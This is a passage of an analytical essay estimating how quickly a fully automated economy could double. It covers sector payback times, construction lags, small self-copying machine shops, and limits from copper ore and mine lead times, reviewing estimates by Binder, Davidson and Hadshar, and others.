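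The figure of 0.48 is uncertain. Binder's earlier calculation gave 0.61 for solar power at 2023 prices without storage, even though that economy still included offices and canteens and should have grown more slowly. The two calculations evidently differ in how they electrify industry or in how much equipment they assign to solar power. In both, an all-solar economy grows more slowly than a fossil one, but they differ on how close energy comes to being the only limit.

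Computing has the shortest payback time in the table, which fits Binder's view that chips are too small a part of the economy's equipment to slow it much. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested analysing chip production as a possible bottleneck, he replied that the industry could make up for long production times by starting more chips at once. But a payback time measures only how much an industry must build, and it applies only if the industry already knows how to make everything in the table.

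### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of sectors, which today's economy doesn't. Suppose the economy in the two-sector example starts with 200 tonnes of machinery in power plants and 800 tonnes in factories, when the right split is 40% power plants and 60% factories. There is only enough electricity to run the factories at 38% of capacity, so all new machines should go into power plants. Power plants then grow at 2.5 per year, the limit set by their own payback time, and reach the right share after about five months. From then on, both sectors grow at 1.0 per year.

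Binder simulated this adjustment for the American economy with 71 sectors. A planner decides how much each sector produces and where its new equipment goes, while people keep consuming what they do now. Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes far less of them than fast growth requires. Utilities (mainly electricity) are the slowest of the key sectors. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less slack to redirect, and they need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Every other sector needs power, so Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy.

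| Years until utilities reach | 2 times today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour, present hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Labour replaced at a cost, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Labour replaced at a cost, around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The first doubling takes 2.4 to 4.3 years, and construction delays would lengthen this. Later doublings come faster as the mix improves. In the bottom row, the third doubling takes 1.1 years, close to this model's long-run minimum of one year.

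The power supply limits growth for the first few years, even in a fossil-fuelled economy where energy doesn't limit it in the long run. Most of this is a start-up delay, which would be shorter if the economy began with more power plants and machine shops. Companies may have built some of these extra plants and shops by the time AI can do all the work.

Binder finds that tearing down unneeded buildings for their materials would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of structures and equipment, but most of it is in use, and materials from a house are not much help in building a steelworks.

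Investing a larger share of output speeds growth only up to a point. With factories running around the clock and no construction delays, utilities double in 3.8 years if the economy invests 30% of its output and in 2.6 years if it invests 50%. Above about 70%, investing more makes no difference, because the sectors that make equipment can't expand any faster.

A small group of investors could also start the process without the rest of the economy. Suppose they put a fraction s of national output into a separate automated sector that grows at a rate g and reinvests everything. If the economy needs k dollars of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after

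t = ln(1 + gk/s)/g years

With g at 0.56 and k at 3, the wait is 4.7 years if 13% of output is invested, 9.2 years if 1% is invested, and 13.3 years if 0.1% is invested. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the wait because most of the automated sector's equipment comes from its own growth. The wait therefore depends much more on how fast the sector can reproduce itself than on how much money it starts with.

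### A simpler estimate

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar doubling time with much less data. In *The industrial explosion*, they divide the value of American manufacturers' equipment and buildings, $5.4 trillion, by the value those manufacturers added in 2022, $2.6 trillion. (They mistakenly write billions instead of trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) The result, about two years, is their first guess at the doubling time.

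That is how long the factories would take to replace themselves if none of the new equipment produced anything in the meantime. If new factories start work at once, the growth rate is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 per year, and the doubling time is 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar then argue that running day and night would more than make up for the cost of robots, and that AI management could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

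Their estimate covers only manufacturers, not the mines, power plants and builders that supply them. Leaving these suppliers out amounts to assuming that they need no more equipment per dollar than factories do, but power plants need a good deal more. The estimate also ignores wear on equipment. Both omissions make growth look too fast. Correcting them would lower the first figure, 0.48, which is already below the 0.56 that Binder finds for present working hours.

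They give less weight to a second approach. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new generation would need new factories almost immediately, and the factory cost per robot would be about ten times as high. Correcting for this raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and the saving on human engineers and managers brings it back to about one year.

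The agreement with Binder is limited confirmation because the two estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the first approach, and Arnscheidt also did early work on Binder's series. Both estimates use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The comparison of 18 countries uses different data, but Binder made it himself, in an appendix written with a lot of help from AI. A separate team working from the same public tables could provide a much better check.

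### Objections to the method

Input-output tables record dollars, although growth depends on tonnes and kilowatt-hours. This makes little difference in the two-sector example, because the prices cancel. Suppose electricity costs 5 cents per kWh and machinery $15,000 a tonne. A power plant then needs $6 of machinery for each dollar of yearly output, and a dollar of machinery takes 6.7 cents of electricity to make. Multiplying these gives the same 0.4 years as before. If the price of electricity doubled, the plant would need only $3 of machinery per dollar of yearly output, but a dollar of machinery would take 13.3 cents of electricity, so the product would still be 0.4 years.

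Prices cancel out only if every buyer pays the same price and each sector makes one uniform product, but real sectors combine many products. If one sector includes both cheap and advanced chips, the calculation assumes that a robot maker and a toy maker buy the same mix. Dividing the economy into more sectors would help. For the United States, going from 45 sectors to 398 raises the calculated growth rate from 0.54 to 0.61. But even with 398 sectors, the calculation could miss an essential product that takes far more equipment to make than the others in its sector.

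The recipes also stay fixed as the economy grows. This mostly makes the results too low, as Binder's calculations with other methods show, and engineers usually find cheaper methods when they build a lot of something. It could make the results too high where growth raises costs, as when mines must use poorer ore.

The treatment of trade is a more serious weakness for an independent industry. The calculation assumes a closed economy and treats every input, including imported components, as if American factories had made it by American methods. The growth rate therefore assumes parts closure, which nobody has shown the United States could achieve. The comparison between countries doesn't show whether closure is achievable, because all 18 import many of their components, and China, South Korea and Taiwan are not among them.

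The largest assumption is full automation, but it matters mainly for mines, utilities, builders and factories, because the growth rate depends almost entirely on them. Binder points out that the rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. If robots couldn't do a few manual jobs, that wouldn't slow growth at first, since people freed from other work could do them. But if robots were slow at most factory and construction work, or broke down often, the economy would need many more of them, and the column with tenfold costs would be the better guide.

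When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview, he objected that a possible explosion need not be a likely one. This is correct as a point about the calculation, because an input-output table can show that factories are able to double every year, but not that anyone will build robots good enough to run them or that governments will allow it.

Binder argues that rapid growth is likely because countries compete. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.80 per year, then after two years one that reinvests everything will have more than twice the output of one that reinvests half. A country that bans the robots falls behind even faster. This gives governments and companies a strong reason to expand, but the argument is about politics, and no production data bear on it directly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full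 automation never comes.

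## How much does construction time slow doubling?

Factories take months or years to build, and the materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing. Most of the growth rates so far are calculated as if a new factory starts work as soon as the industry has produced the steel, concrete and machines for it.

An industry whose factories take two years to build can double in less than two years, because it can start new factories every day rather than finish one round before starting the next. Long construction still slows growth, because the factories that open today are the ones the industry had the resources to start when it was smaller.

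### The lag equation

Let K be the industry's capacity, k the rate at which it would grow if new plants worked immediately, and L the construction lag in years. The industry committed the resources for today's new plants L years ago, so capacity grows according to

dK/dt = k × K(t − L)

If the industry grows steadily at a rate g, its capacity L years ago was exp(−gL) times what it is now. Dividing both sides by today's capacity gives

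g = k × exp(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the faster the industry grows, the smaller it was when it started building the plants that are opening now.

Suppose the construction lag is half a year. An industry with k = 1 then grows at 0.70 per year instead of 1.0, so it doubles in just under 12 months instead of 8.3. An industry with k = 10 grows at 2.65 per year instead of 10, so it doubles in about 95 days instead of 25. With this lag, a tenfold increase in productivity raises the growth rate less than fourfold.

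| Construction lag | Doubling time, k = 1 | Doubling time, k = 10 | Doubling time, k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 253 days | 25 days | 2.5 days |
| 0.1 years | 277 days | 45 days | 15 days |
| 0.25 years | 310 days | 66 days | 27 days |
| 0.5 years | 360 days | 95 days | 44 days |
| 1 year | 446 days | 145 days | 75 days |
| 2 years | 594 days | 230 days | 129 days |

An industry can double in less time than its construction lag, but much of its capital is then tied up in unfinished plants. With k = 10 and a half-year lag, unfinished plants contain nearly three times as much capital as working ones.

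The lag also matters more as other limits ease. With k = 1 and a half-year lag, doubling factory productivity raises growth by 61%, while halving the lag raises it by 16%. With k = 10 and the same starting lag, halving the lag raises growth by 45%, while doubling productivity raises it by 32%. The two changes are equally effective when g times L equals one, which means the industry's doubling time is about 70% of the lag.

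The lag is shorter than the construction time because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts it at about half. If a factory takes a year to build, the first materials are used a year before it opens and the last ones just before, so the average lag is about half a year. Using this average slightly overstates the doubling time when growth is fast. With k = 10 and spending spread evenly over a year, the doubling time is 82 days, compared with 95 days for a single half-year lag.

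### Lags in a whole economy

Binder added lags to the 398-sector calculation, with separate lags for structures and equipment. The calculation assumes that factories run around the clock and that robots and computing are at their central cost. The table gives the maximum annual growth rate.

| Lag for structures | No equipment lag | Five-week equipment lag | Six-month equipment lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
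| None | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Even very slow construction, at four years for a typical building, would lengthen an automated economy's doubling time only from 10.5 months to 17. The lag for structures is about half the construction time, so this case assumes a two-year lag. Delays in making and installing equipment slow doubling about as much as delays in construction, because the fastest-growing economy contains roughly equal amounts of equipment and structures.

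Lags reduce growth by a larger percentage in faster-growing economies. Binder also ran the model with costlier mining and energy, a one-month lag for equipment and a six-month lag for structures. If factories keep their present hours, the lags cut growth from 0.51 to 0.45 per year, or by 12%. If factories run every hour of the year, growth falls from 1.20 to 0.95, or by 21%. The lag equation with a single lag of three and a half months gives 0.45 and 0.92, so it approximates the full model well.

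Construction lags slow growth more while the economy is still changing its mix of industries. Binder thinks the average lag would be between 0.3 and 0.5 years. In his simulation of that change, with factories running around the clock, lags of this length extend the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to about four.

| Average lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
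| None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years more |
| 0.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.9 years more |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 2.2 years more |

A half-year construction lag delays the first doubling by 1.7 years, more than three times the lag, probably because the waits come one after another. The economy has to wait for more machine shops before it can make enough equipment for power plants. Once it has the right mix, the same lag adds only about half a year to each doubling.

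Binder's plastic-film solar system has much shorter lags, so its doubling time rises only from 13 days to 16. Most of its materials take hours to make. The longest step is refining copper and nickel, which takes about a week because the metal builds up slowly on electrodes, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy used to build the system. About two-thirds of that energy goes into parts that wait only a day or two for robots to install them and for the sun to rise.

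Binder then adds a delay at every link in the supply chain to cover transport, storage and loading. Even with a twelve-day delay per link, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, whether or not the system has batteries or a 1,000 km power line.

That result assumes that robots can build the factories about as quickly as the parts become available. To see how much this matters, we can put a longer lag into the equation that gave the 13-day doubling time. Energy that the industry commits some days ahead counts for more by a factor of exp(g × days). Suppose materials wait 2.4 days on average, and each factory takes 168 days to build, which adds an average wait of 84 days for everything that goes into it:

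10.4g × exp(2.4g) + 154g² × exp(86.4g) = 1

The doubling time is then about 29 days. If the factories took two years to build, it would be about 65 days. Slow construction would add several weeks to each doubling, but this power system would still double faster than today's panels, which need eight months or more. The slowdown would be somewhat worse in practice, because the equation leaves out the time needed to build the factories that make the factories.

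### How long plants take to build

The 168 days in that example is Binder's figure for Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest-built large factories on record. Other accounts give longer times because they measure to a later milestone. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) counts eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Ordinary customers received their cars about a year after groundbreaking.

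| Plant | A fast example | More typical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car factory | 8 months to trial production (Tesla, Shanghai) | 10–12 months in China, 2 years or more in most Western countries |
| Large data centre | 4 months (xAI, Memphis) | 2 years or more |
| Solar farm | 8 months for 648 megawatts (Adani, southern India) | about a year |
| Nuclear reactor | 39 months from first concrete to grid connection (Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan) | 7 years or more |
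| Chip plant | 32 months to mass production (TSMC, Kumamoto) | 2–4 years |

Several of the fast figures come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in choosing a favourable starting point. xAI says it built its Memphis data centre in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory building and its own gas turbines. In 2017, Tesla finished a large battery in South Australia about two months after signing the grid connection agreement that started its 100-day deadline, but it had already installed about half the battery when it signed.

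Starting with an existing building can save a lot of time, especially in countries that build slowly. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an American car plant to make robots would take six to ten months, compared with two years or more for a new plant.

In the Second World War, the United States expanded military production quickly by converting existing factories, such as car factories that switched to making military vehicles. Fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months, and tank production grew 4.5-fold a year, doubling in under six months. Synthetic rubber had no comparable factories to convert, and building that industry from almost nothing took four years, even with huge government spending.

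An automated industry could get a similar head start from today's car plants, but only for the first few doublings. After that, nearly all its factories would have to be new.

Lead times can also grow with the size of a project. An AI company that needs a few chips can rent them at once, but one that needs many more now has to wait several years for new data centres and chip plants, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait, as Epoch AI estimates, growth should keep slowing for a company that builds ever larger projects. But an industry that builds many identical plants side by side need not wait longer for each one, as long as its suppliers grow too.

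### What automation could speed up

The time before a plant opens includes waiting for permits, waiting for equipment, physical construction, and commissioning (testing the plant and bringing it up to full production). Automation would affect each differently.

Permits and grid connections can take longer than construction. American power projects that opened in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection almost five years earlier, though a solar farm takes only about a year to build. AI could prepare the applications and studies much faster, but governments would still decide how long the public has to object. Binder's faster growth estimates assume that these delays disappear entirely, which is physically possible but depends on political decisions.

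Buyers also often wait much longer for equipment than manufacturers take to make it. A large power transformer takes about three months to build, according to Binder, but buyers can wait years because factories have so many earlier orders. Buyers of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips, wait 12 to 18 months. Assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the chip plant, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by a Samsung engineer.

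Building more transformer factories would shorten the queue for transformers. The queue is therefore mainly a start-up delay, unless the factories can never catch up with demand. In an economy where every sector grows at the same rate, the only unavoidable wait is the three months it takes to make a transformer.

The most obvious way to speed up physical construction is to work around the clock. A week has 168 hours, and a building crew typically works about 40 of them. If all the work could continue day and night, a two-year project would take less than six months. Crews can also work in parallel. In a competition in the early 1980s, builders put up a complete wooden house in under three hours, after months of planning.

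Factories are more complicated than houses, but machines already do most of the heavy work of building them, such as leveling the site, digging the trenches, pumping the concrete and lifting the steel. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lists the jobs people still do by hand, such as joining buried pipes, tying reinforcing bars and bolting steel beams in place. He thinks robots could do these because the parts are large and the work is coarse. He has not checked this task by task, and he expects fitting out chemical plants and chip plants to be harder.

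TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about 42 months from the start of construction to mass production, compared with 32 months for its plant in Kumamoto, Japan. The company blamed part of the delay in Arizona on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment. Skilled robots would help relieve such a shortage.

Some of the remaining delays come from chemistry and heat.

| Process | Time it takes now | Why it takes that long |
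| --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete reaching full strength | about a month | the cement reacts slowly with water |
| Heating a new coke oven | 2–3 months | the bricks crack if they heat up too fast |
| Making an advanced computer chip | about 3 months | a wafer goes through thousands of steps in order |
| Testing new chip-making equipment | weeks to months | some faults appear only after long use |
| Making steel | about 3 days | melting, casting and cooling |

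Some of these times can be shortened. The Samsung engineer says that concrete that became strong in hours instead of weeks would give him reason to reconsider how firm these physical limits are. Contractors who repair runways already use special cements that can carry aircraft within hours, though they cost more. Ordinary concrete is usually strong enough to build on well before it reaches full strength, and builders can make concrete parts elsewhere while they prepare the site.

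Chips spend part of their three months in production waiting for machines, because manufacturers keep wafers queued at each expensive machine so that it never stands idle. Spare machines would shorten the wait. Binder assumes that AI could cut both production times and the time to commission heavy industrial plants to about a third of their current length. That is plausible for wafers, which spend much of their time in queues, but less so for coke ovens, where the best way to save time may be to switch to making steel without coke.

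The Samsung engineer is much more pessimistic. He estimates that even with humanoid robots, AI would raise the growth of advanced chip production from 14% a year to only 17–18%, shortening the doubling time from a little over five years to a little over four. He calls this a guess, and it covers only the next two to three years. Since a new chip plant takes two to four years to build, hardly any plant started with the help of robots would open within that period. His estimate is better evidence of a long start-up delay than of slow growth afterwards. Know-how also limits speed, because engineers need time to learn how to get a plant's defect rate low enough.

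### Paying to build faster

Davidson and Hadshar argue that building very fast is much more expensive. Extra crews get in each other's way, and specialists and machines sit idle until they are needed. In the three-hour house competition, many of the builders spent most of the time watching.

In the lag equation, paying more for a plant lowers k, because the same resources buy less capacity, while finishing sooner lowers L. Cutting the average wait by one month is worthwhile if it multiplies the plant's cost by less than exp(g/12). At today's interest rates of around 5%, a month saved is worth paying only about 0.4% more for the plant. It is worth paying 6% more in an industry that grows at 0.70 per year, and 25% more in one that grows at 2.65 per year.

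Suppose an industry can halve a six-month lag by paying twice as much for every plant:

| Growth rate per year | Normal plants, 6-month lag | Plants at twice the cost, 3-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| k = 10 | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| k = 100 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

Rushing construction would be a serious mistake for the slowest of these industries but a good investment for the fastest. The extra cost is therefore a strong reason not to expect today's factories to double in a few months by building in a hurry. It is a weaker reason to rule out such fast doubling in an industry that is already highly productive, because that industry could afford to pay a lot for speed.

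Today's builders also have little reason to look for cheaper ways to build fast, since finishing a month earlier saves them so little. Part of the extra cost of building fast comes from human labour, such as overtime and idle specialists. A robot that could lay pipes in the morning and wire a control room in the afternoon would spend less time waiting. But robots would not prevent the mistakes that come from making parts before anyone can measure the space they have to fit.

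### Smaller machines

Smaller machines can also work faster. A cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. A machine at one-fifth scale makes smaller parts, but it weighs 1/125 as much and can copy itself in a fifth of the time, so each kilogram of machinery produces five times as much in a given period.

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), by the engineer Carl Feynman, describes a design based on this idea. His "Autofac" is a one-metre metal shed that weighs about 50 kg and contains a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools, all about one-fifth normal size. AI in a remote data centre would control it.

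Feynman estimates that one machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in a full-sized machine shop. He divides this by five for the smaller scale and by four because a robot could work without rest. He then doubles the result because the robot would be clumsier than a person, which gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. In a comment on Binder's series, Feynman contrasts this with Binder's much longer doubling times and suggests that an industry should do most of its growing at small scale and build full-sized machines only at the end.

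The scaling argument is sound for cutting and assembling metal. Freitas and Merkle describe a similar result by the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall for a factory where small machines feed parts to larger ones. Each time the factory adds a stage twice as large, its mass rises eightfold but its output only fourfold, so it takes twice as long to make its own mass in products.

Freitas and Merkle compared replication time with mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of which were only designs. On their trend line, a 50 kg replicator would take about a year and a half to copy itself, 15 times as long as the Autofac. The trend mostly reflects animals and plants, which have to build themselves from food or soil. The Autofac would start with 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts supplied from outside, so it should be faster.

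Those outside supplies are the main weakness of the five-week figure. Steelmaking doesn't work better at a smaller scale, because a small mass of molten metal loses heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest practical batch is about a cubic metre, enough for roughly 100 Autofacs. Ovens and electric motors don't scale down well either. A network of Autofacs would therefore have to wait for full-sized steelworks, and would also need someone else to make its electronics.

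Binder's payback times give a rough idea of how much small machines could help a complete economy. Machine tools and machine shops account for about 0.13 of the 0.87 years it takes to reproduce the economy's equipment. If smaller versions worked five times as fast, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.3 per year. The gain would be larger if the factories that make vehicles, robots and other machinery could shrink too. Small machines could then avoid much of the penalty for building fast, because they save time without extra crews or idle equipment.

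Small machines would still face an energy limit. An Autofac draws 3 kilowatts, so in five weeks it uses about 2,600 kWh, or more than 50 kWh for each kilogram of the finished copy. Making the steel adds about 200 kWh. If the network had to build its own power supply from solar panels with a one-year energy payback time, it would need at least about nine months to double, even though each machine could copy itself in five weeks. With Binder's film panels, the minimum doubling time set by energy would fall to about five weeks, about the same as the limit set by machining.

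## Do raw materials limit the speed of growth or only its final size?

The amount of ore in the ground limits how large an automated industry can become, but the capacity of mines and smelters can also limit how fast it grows. Small machines that could copy themselves in weeks would still have to wait for steel and copper.

Copper is a good test of whether raw materials limit the speed or the final size of growth, because motors, transformers and cables all use it, and declining ore grades affect it more than any other bulk metal.

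### How many doublings the copper allows

World mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's annual summary, *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). Reserves, the copper that companies could profitably mine now, are 980 million tonnes. The Survey estimated in 2015 that known deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper, including copper too expensive to mine today, and that undiscovered deposits held another 3.5 billion.

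At today's output, the reserves would last 43 years. If output doubled every year, they would last just under five years, and the full 5 billion tonnes would last a little over seven. Fast growth therefore reaches a size limit quickly, and even a large error in the estimate of how much is left moves the date by only a year or two.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all the copper ever mined at about 800 million tonnes and assumes that nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings and equipment would then take another 800 million tonnes, which the reserves could supply. The next two doublings would take 1.6 billion and 3.2 billion tonnes. Together, the three would take 5.6 billion tonnes, more than the Survey estimates is left.

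If machines kept their present copper content, the world economy would run out of copper just short of three doublings. An automated industry that began with 1% of the copper now in use could double about nine times if it got all the copper still in the ground.

### Poorer ore

In 1900, copper miners typically dug ore that was 2% copper, so they needed 50 tonnes of ore for each tonne of metal. Ore now averages about 0.5% copper, so they need 200 tonnes. Binder estimates how much further the grade would fall if miners used the best remaining deposits first.

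| World's copper in use | Ore grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne, compared with now | Energy per tonne, compared with now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's amount | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The mining equipment needed rises in proportion to the amount of ore. Energy use rises more slowly because the mine grinds the ore and separates out a concentrate for the smelter, and this concentrate is about 30% copper whatever the ore's grade. The last column uses a result Binder cites from a study of 34 metals, in which halving the grade raised the energy for the whole supply chain by about half. The tenfold row is mostly hypothetical, since it would take more copper than the Survey thinks exists in minable deposits.

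Copper becomes abruptly harder to extract when the ore grade falls to around 0.1%. In richer rock, copper forms separate mineral grains that a plant can float out of the crushed ore. In poorer rock, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, and a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically to get them out. According to Binder, this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy, so rock below this grade is effectively unusable as a source of copper.

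Until then, declining ore quality barely slows growth. In Binder's 398-sector model, doubling the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.788 to 0.786 per year, and a fivefold increase lowers it to 0.780. The effect is small because these mines use only a small part of the economy's equipment.

Mining costs can also rise for other reasons. According to *Acid test* (2026), a news report on the International Energy Agency's latest minerals outlook, the capital cost of expanding existing copper mines has risen by 65% since 2020. Average ore grades have fallen by 40% since 1991, which is far too slow to explain that rise. But the model implies that a cost increase of this size would also have little effect on growth.

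### Replacing copper

Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so an industry is unlikely to run out of it. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which most factories could accept.

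Switching to aluminium would not take much more energy either. Binder's figures are 76 megajoules per kilogram for aluminium and 37 for copper, and since the aluminium wire weighs half as much, the two wires take about the same energy to produce. If copper ore grades fell to 0.15%, the copper wire would take twice as much energy as the aluminium one. A copper shortage would therefore make many machines bulkier, but it probably wouldn't stop an industry from growing.

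Iron, the main material of a fast-growing economy, is even less of a problem. Mined ores range from about 30% to 65% iron, so a tonne of iron from the poorest takes only about twice as much rock as a tonne from the best.

Some minor metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium helps strong magnets keep working at high temperatures, but it occurs mixed with other rare earths. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in unwanted metals. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors would have to be redesigned to use them or to work without permanent magnets.

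### Scarce elements in the plastic-film solar system

Binder's plastic-film panels and iron-air batteries use very little material per watt, but some of their elements are rare. The next table shows each element's reserves divided by the amount the system needs with a 1,000 km power line. One terawatt (TW) is 1,000 gigawatts, and the world now generates an average of about 3.5 TW of electricity.

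| Element | Main use in the system | Power at which reserves run out | Doublings from today's electricity supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | light-absorbing layers | about 60 TW | 4 |
| Iodine | light-absorbing layers | about 70 TW | 4 |
| Tin | panel layers | about 480 TW | 7 |
| Nickel | batteries | about 540 TW | 7 |
| Copper | cables and converters | about 1,100 TW | 8 |

Covering all the world's land with the film would provide about 6,000 TW, or nearly 11 doublings. According to Binder, iodine and caesium become limiting at around 100 TW, tin near 1,000 TW, and copper only once the film covers most of the land.

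His conclusion about copper holds only if we count deposits that nobody has found yet. Copper reserves would run out with less than a fifth of the land covered. All 5 billion tonnes in the Survey's estimate would be enough for about 95% of the land, with no copper left for anything else. He also leaves out nickel, although by his own figures its reserves would run out at about the same point as tin's.

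The iodine shortage is the easiest of these to solve. Seawater contains about 90 billion tonnes of iodine, but only 0.06 grams per tonne of water. The system needs about 0.09 grams per watt, the amount in 1.5 tonnes of seawater. Lifting that much water 10 metres takes about 0.15 megajoules, which one watt supplies in under two days. Extracting the iodine would take more energy, and no plant would capture all of it, so the total energy needed could be several times higher. The energy payback time would probably rise from about ten days to weeks rather than months.

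Caesium is more difficult because known reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes. Binder thinks a film without caesium should be possible but has not designed one.

These figures also cover only the materials to build the system once, but its parts last just a year. If the system stopped growing at 500 TW and threw away its old panels, it would need about 6 million tonnes of new tin every year, as much as the world's entire reserves. It would therefore have to recycle nearly all its tin. Recycling matters less while the system is doubling every few weeks, because nearly all of its panels are still in use.

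### Mines that take years to open

Mines open slowly even when ore is plentiful. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), a study from the data company S&P Global, finds that 232 mines and planned mines average 16 years from discovery to production. The 203 now operating took 14 years on average, while the 29 that have not yet opened will take nearly 30.

The wait between discovering a deposit and opening a mine seems to be getting longer. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reports an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. Part of this rise may come from how the samples are chosen. The 2026 study includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s took ten years at most.

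Construction accounts for only a small part of the time it takes to open a mine. In an earlier study of 127 mines, Manalo (2023) found that exploration and engineering studies took an average of 12.4 years for copper mines, whose total lead time was about 14 years. Permits can take seven to ten years in the United States but only about two in Canada and Australia. Some American projects get permits much faster, such as the Eagle nickel and copper mine in Michigan, which got its mining permit just over a year after completing its studies.

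An industry trying to grow quickly could skip most exploration at first, because companies have already explored the deposits that contain today's 980 million tonnes of reserves, but it would still have to build the mines.

A reader of *The industrial explosion* argued in the comments that the time needed to open a mine makes rapid doubling impossible. The reader estimated that exploration and studies take over a decade, planning and permits 1.8 years, and construction and start-up 2.6 years. A commenter who appears to be Davidson or Hadshar replied that even if construction takes three years, an industry could double more often than that. An industry that doubles every year could start building eight times its present mining capacity today, and the mines would open in three years, when it had grown eightfold and needed them.

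The reply is correct as arithmetic, but building so far ahead sacrifices a lot of growth. By the reasoning behind the lag equation, resources that an industry commits three years early could otherwise have grown by a factor of exp(3g), which is about ten at a growth rate of 0.78 per year. The effect is similar to mines needing ten times as much capital, a case that Binder's model covers.

| Mines that need ten times the capital | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
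| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.77 | 11 months |
| Coal | 0.75 | 11 months |
| Stone, sand and other non-metallic minerals | 0.73 | 11.5 months |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.71 | 12 months |
| Oil and gas | 0.41 | 20 months |
| All of these | 0.32 | 26 months |

If all the metal mines took three years to build, the economy would still double in about a year. The actual slowdown would be smaller than the model estimates, because builders spend money throughout construction rather than all at the start. The slowdown from copper alone could be somewhat larger, because the model gives copper mines the average capital intensity of a broad mining group.

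The answer changes if everything else can double in weeks or months. A tenfold penalty corresponds to a wait of 3.3 doublings, however long each doubling takes. An industry that doubled every three months would need to open mines in ten months to keep the penalty that low. If its mines still took three years, it would have to start building 4,096 times its present mining capacity, which is far more than it could build. An industry with slow mines could therefore double every year but not every month, unless it can get its metal some other way.

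Raw materials also cause a start-up delay. New mines would not open for the first few years, so a growing industry would have to outbid other users for copper from existing mines. If it started by using 1% of world copper output and doubled every year, it would need 8% after three years.

That copper would come from a market that is already tight. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects mines now operating or planned to fall about 25% short of the world's copper needs in 2035. Smelters, by contrast, have spare capacity. Those outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025, and the standard fee that mines pay them to process concentrate has fallen to zero. Mining is therefore a slower step than smelting in expanding the copper supply.

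Mines can also run short of the chemicals they need to process ore. More than 15% of the world's new copper comes from plants that dissolve it out of the ore with sulphuric acid. *Acid test* describes how, in 2026, conflict in the Middle East cut off about half the seaborne trade in sulphur, which is used to make the acid, and China banned exports of the acid itself. Acid makes up only about 13% of these plants' average costs, but some had just 30 to 60 days of supplies left. An independent industry would have to make its own acid too.

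### Why oil and gas are different

Oil and gas affect growth much more than metals because their wells and equipment account for far more capital than any other kind of mining. The 0.41 in the table somewhat overstates the effect of a three-year delay, because a delay reduces growth less when growth is already slower. Allowing for this gives a growth rate of about 0.56 per year, or a doubling every 15 months.

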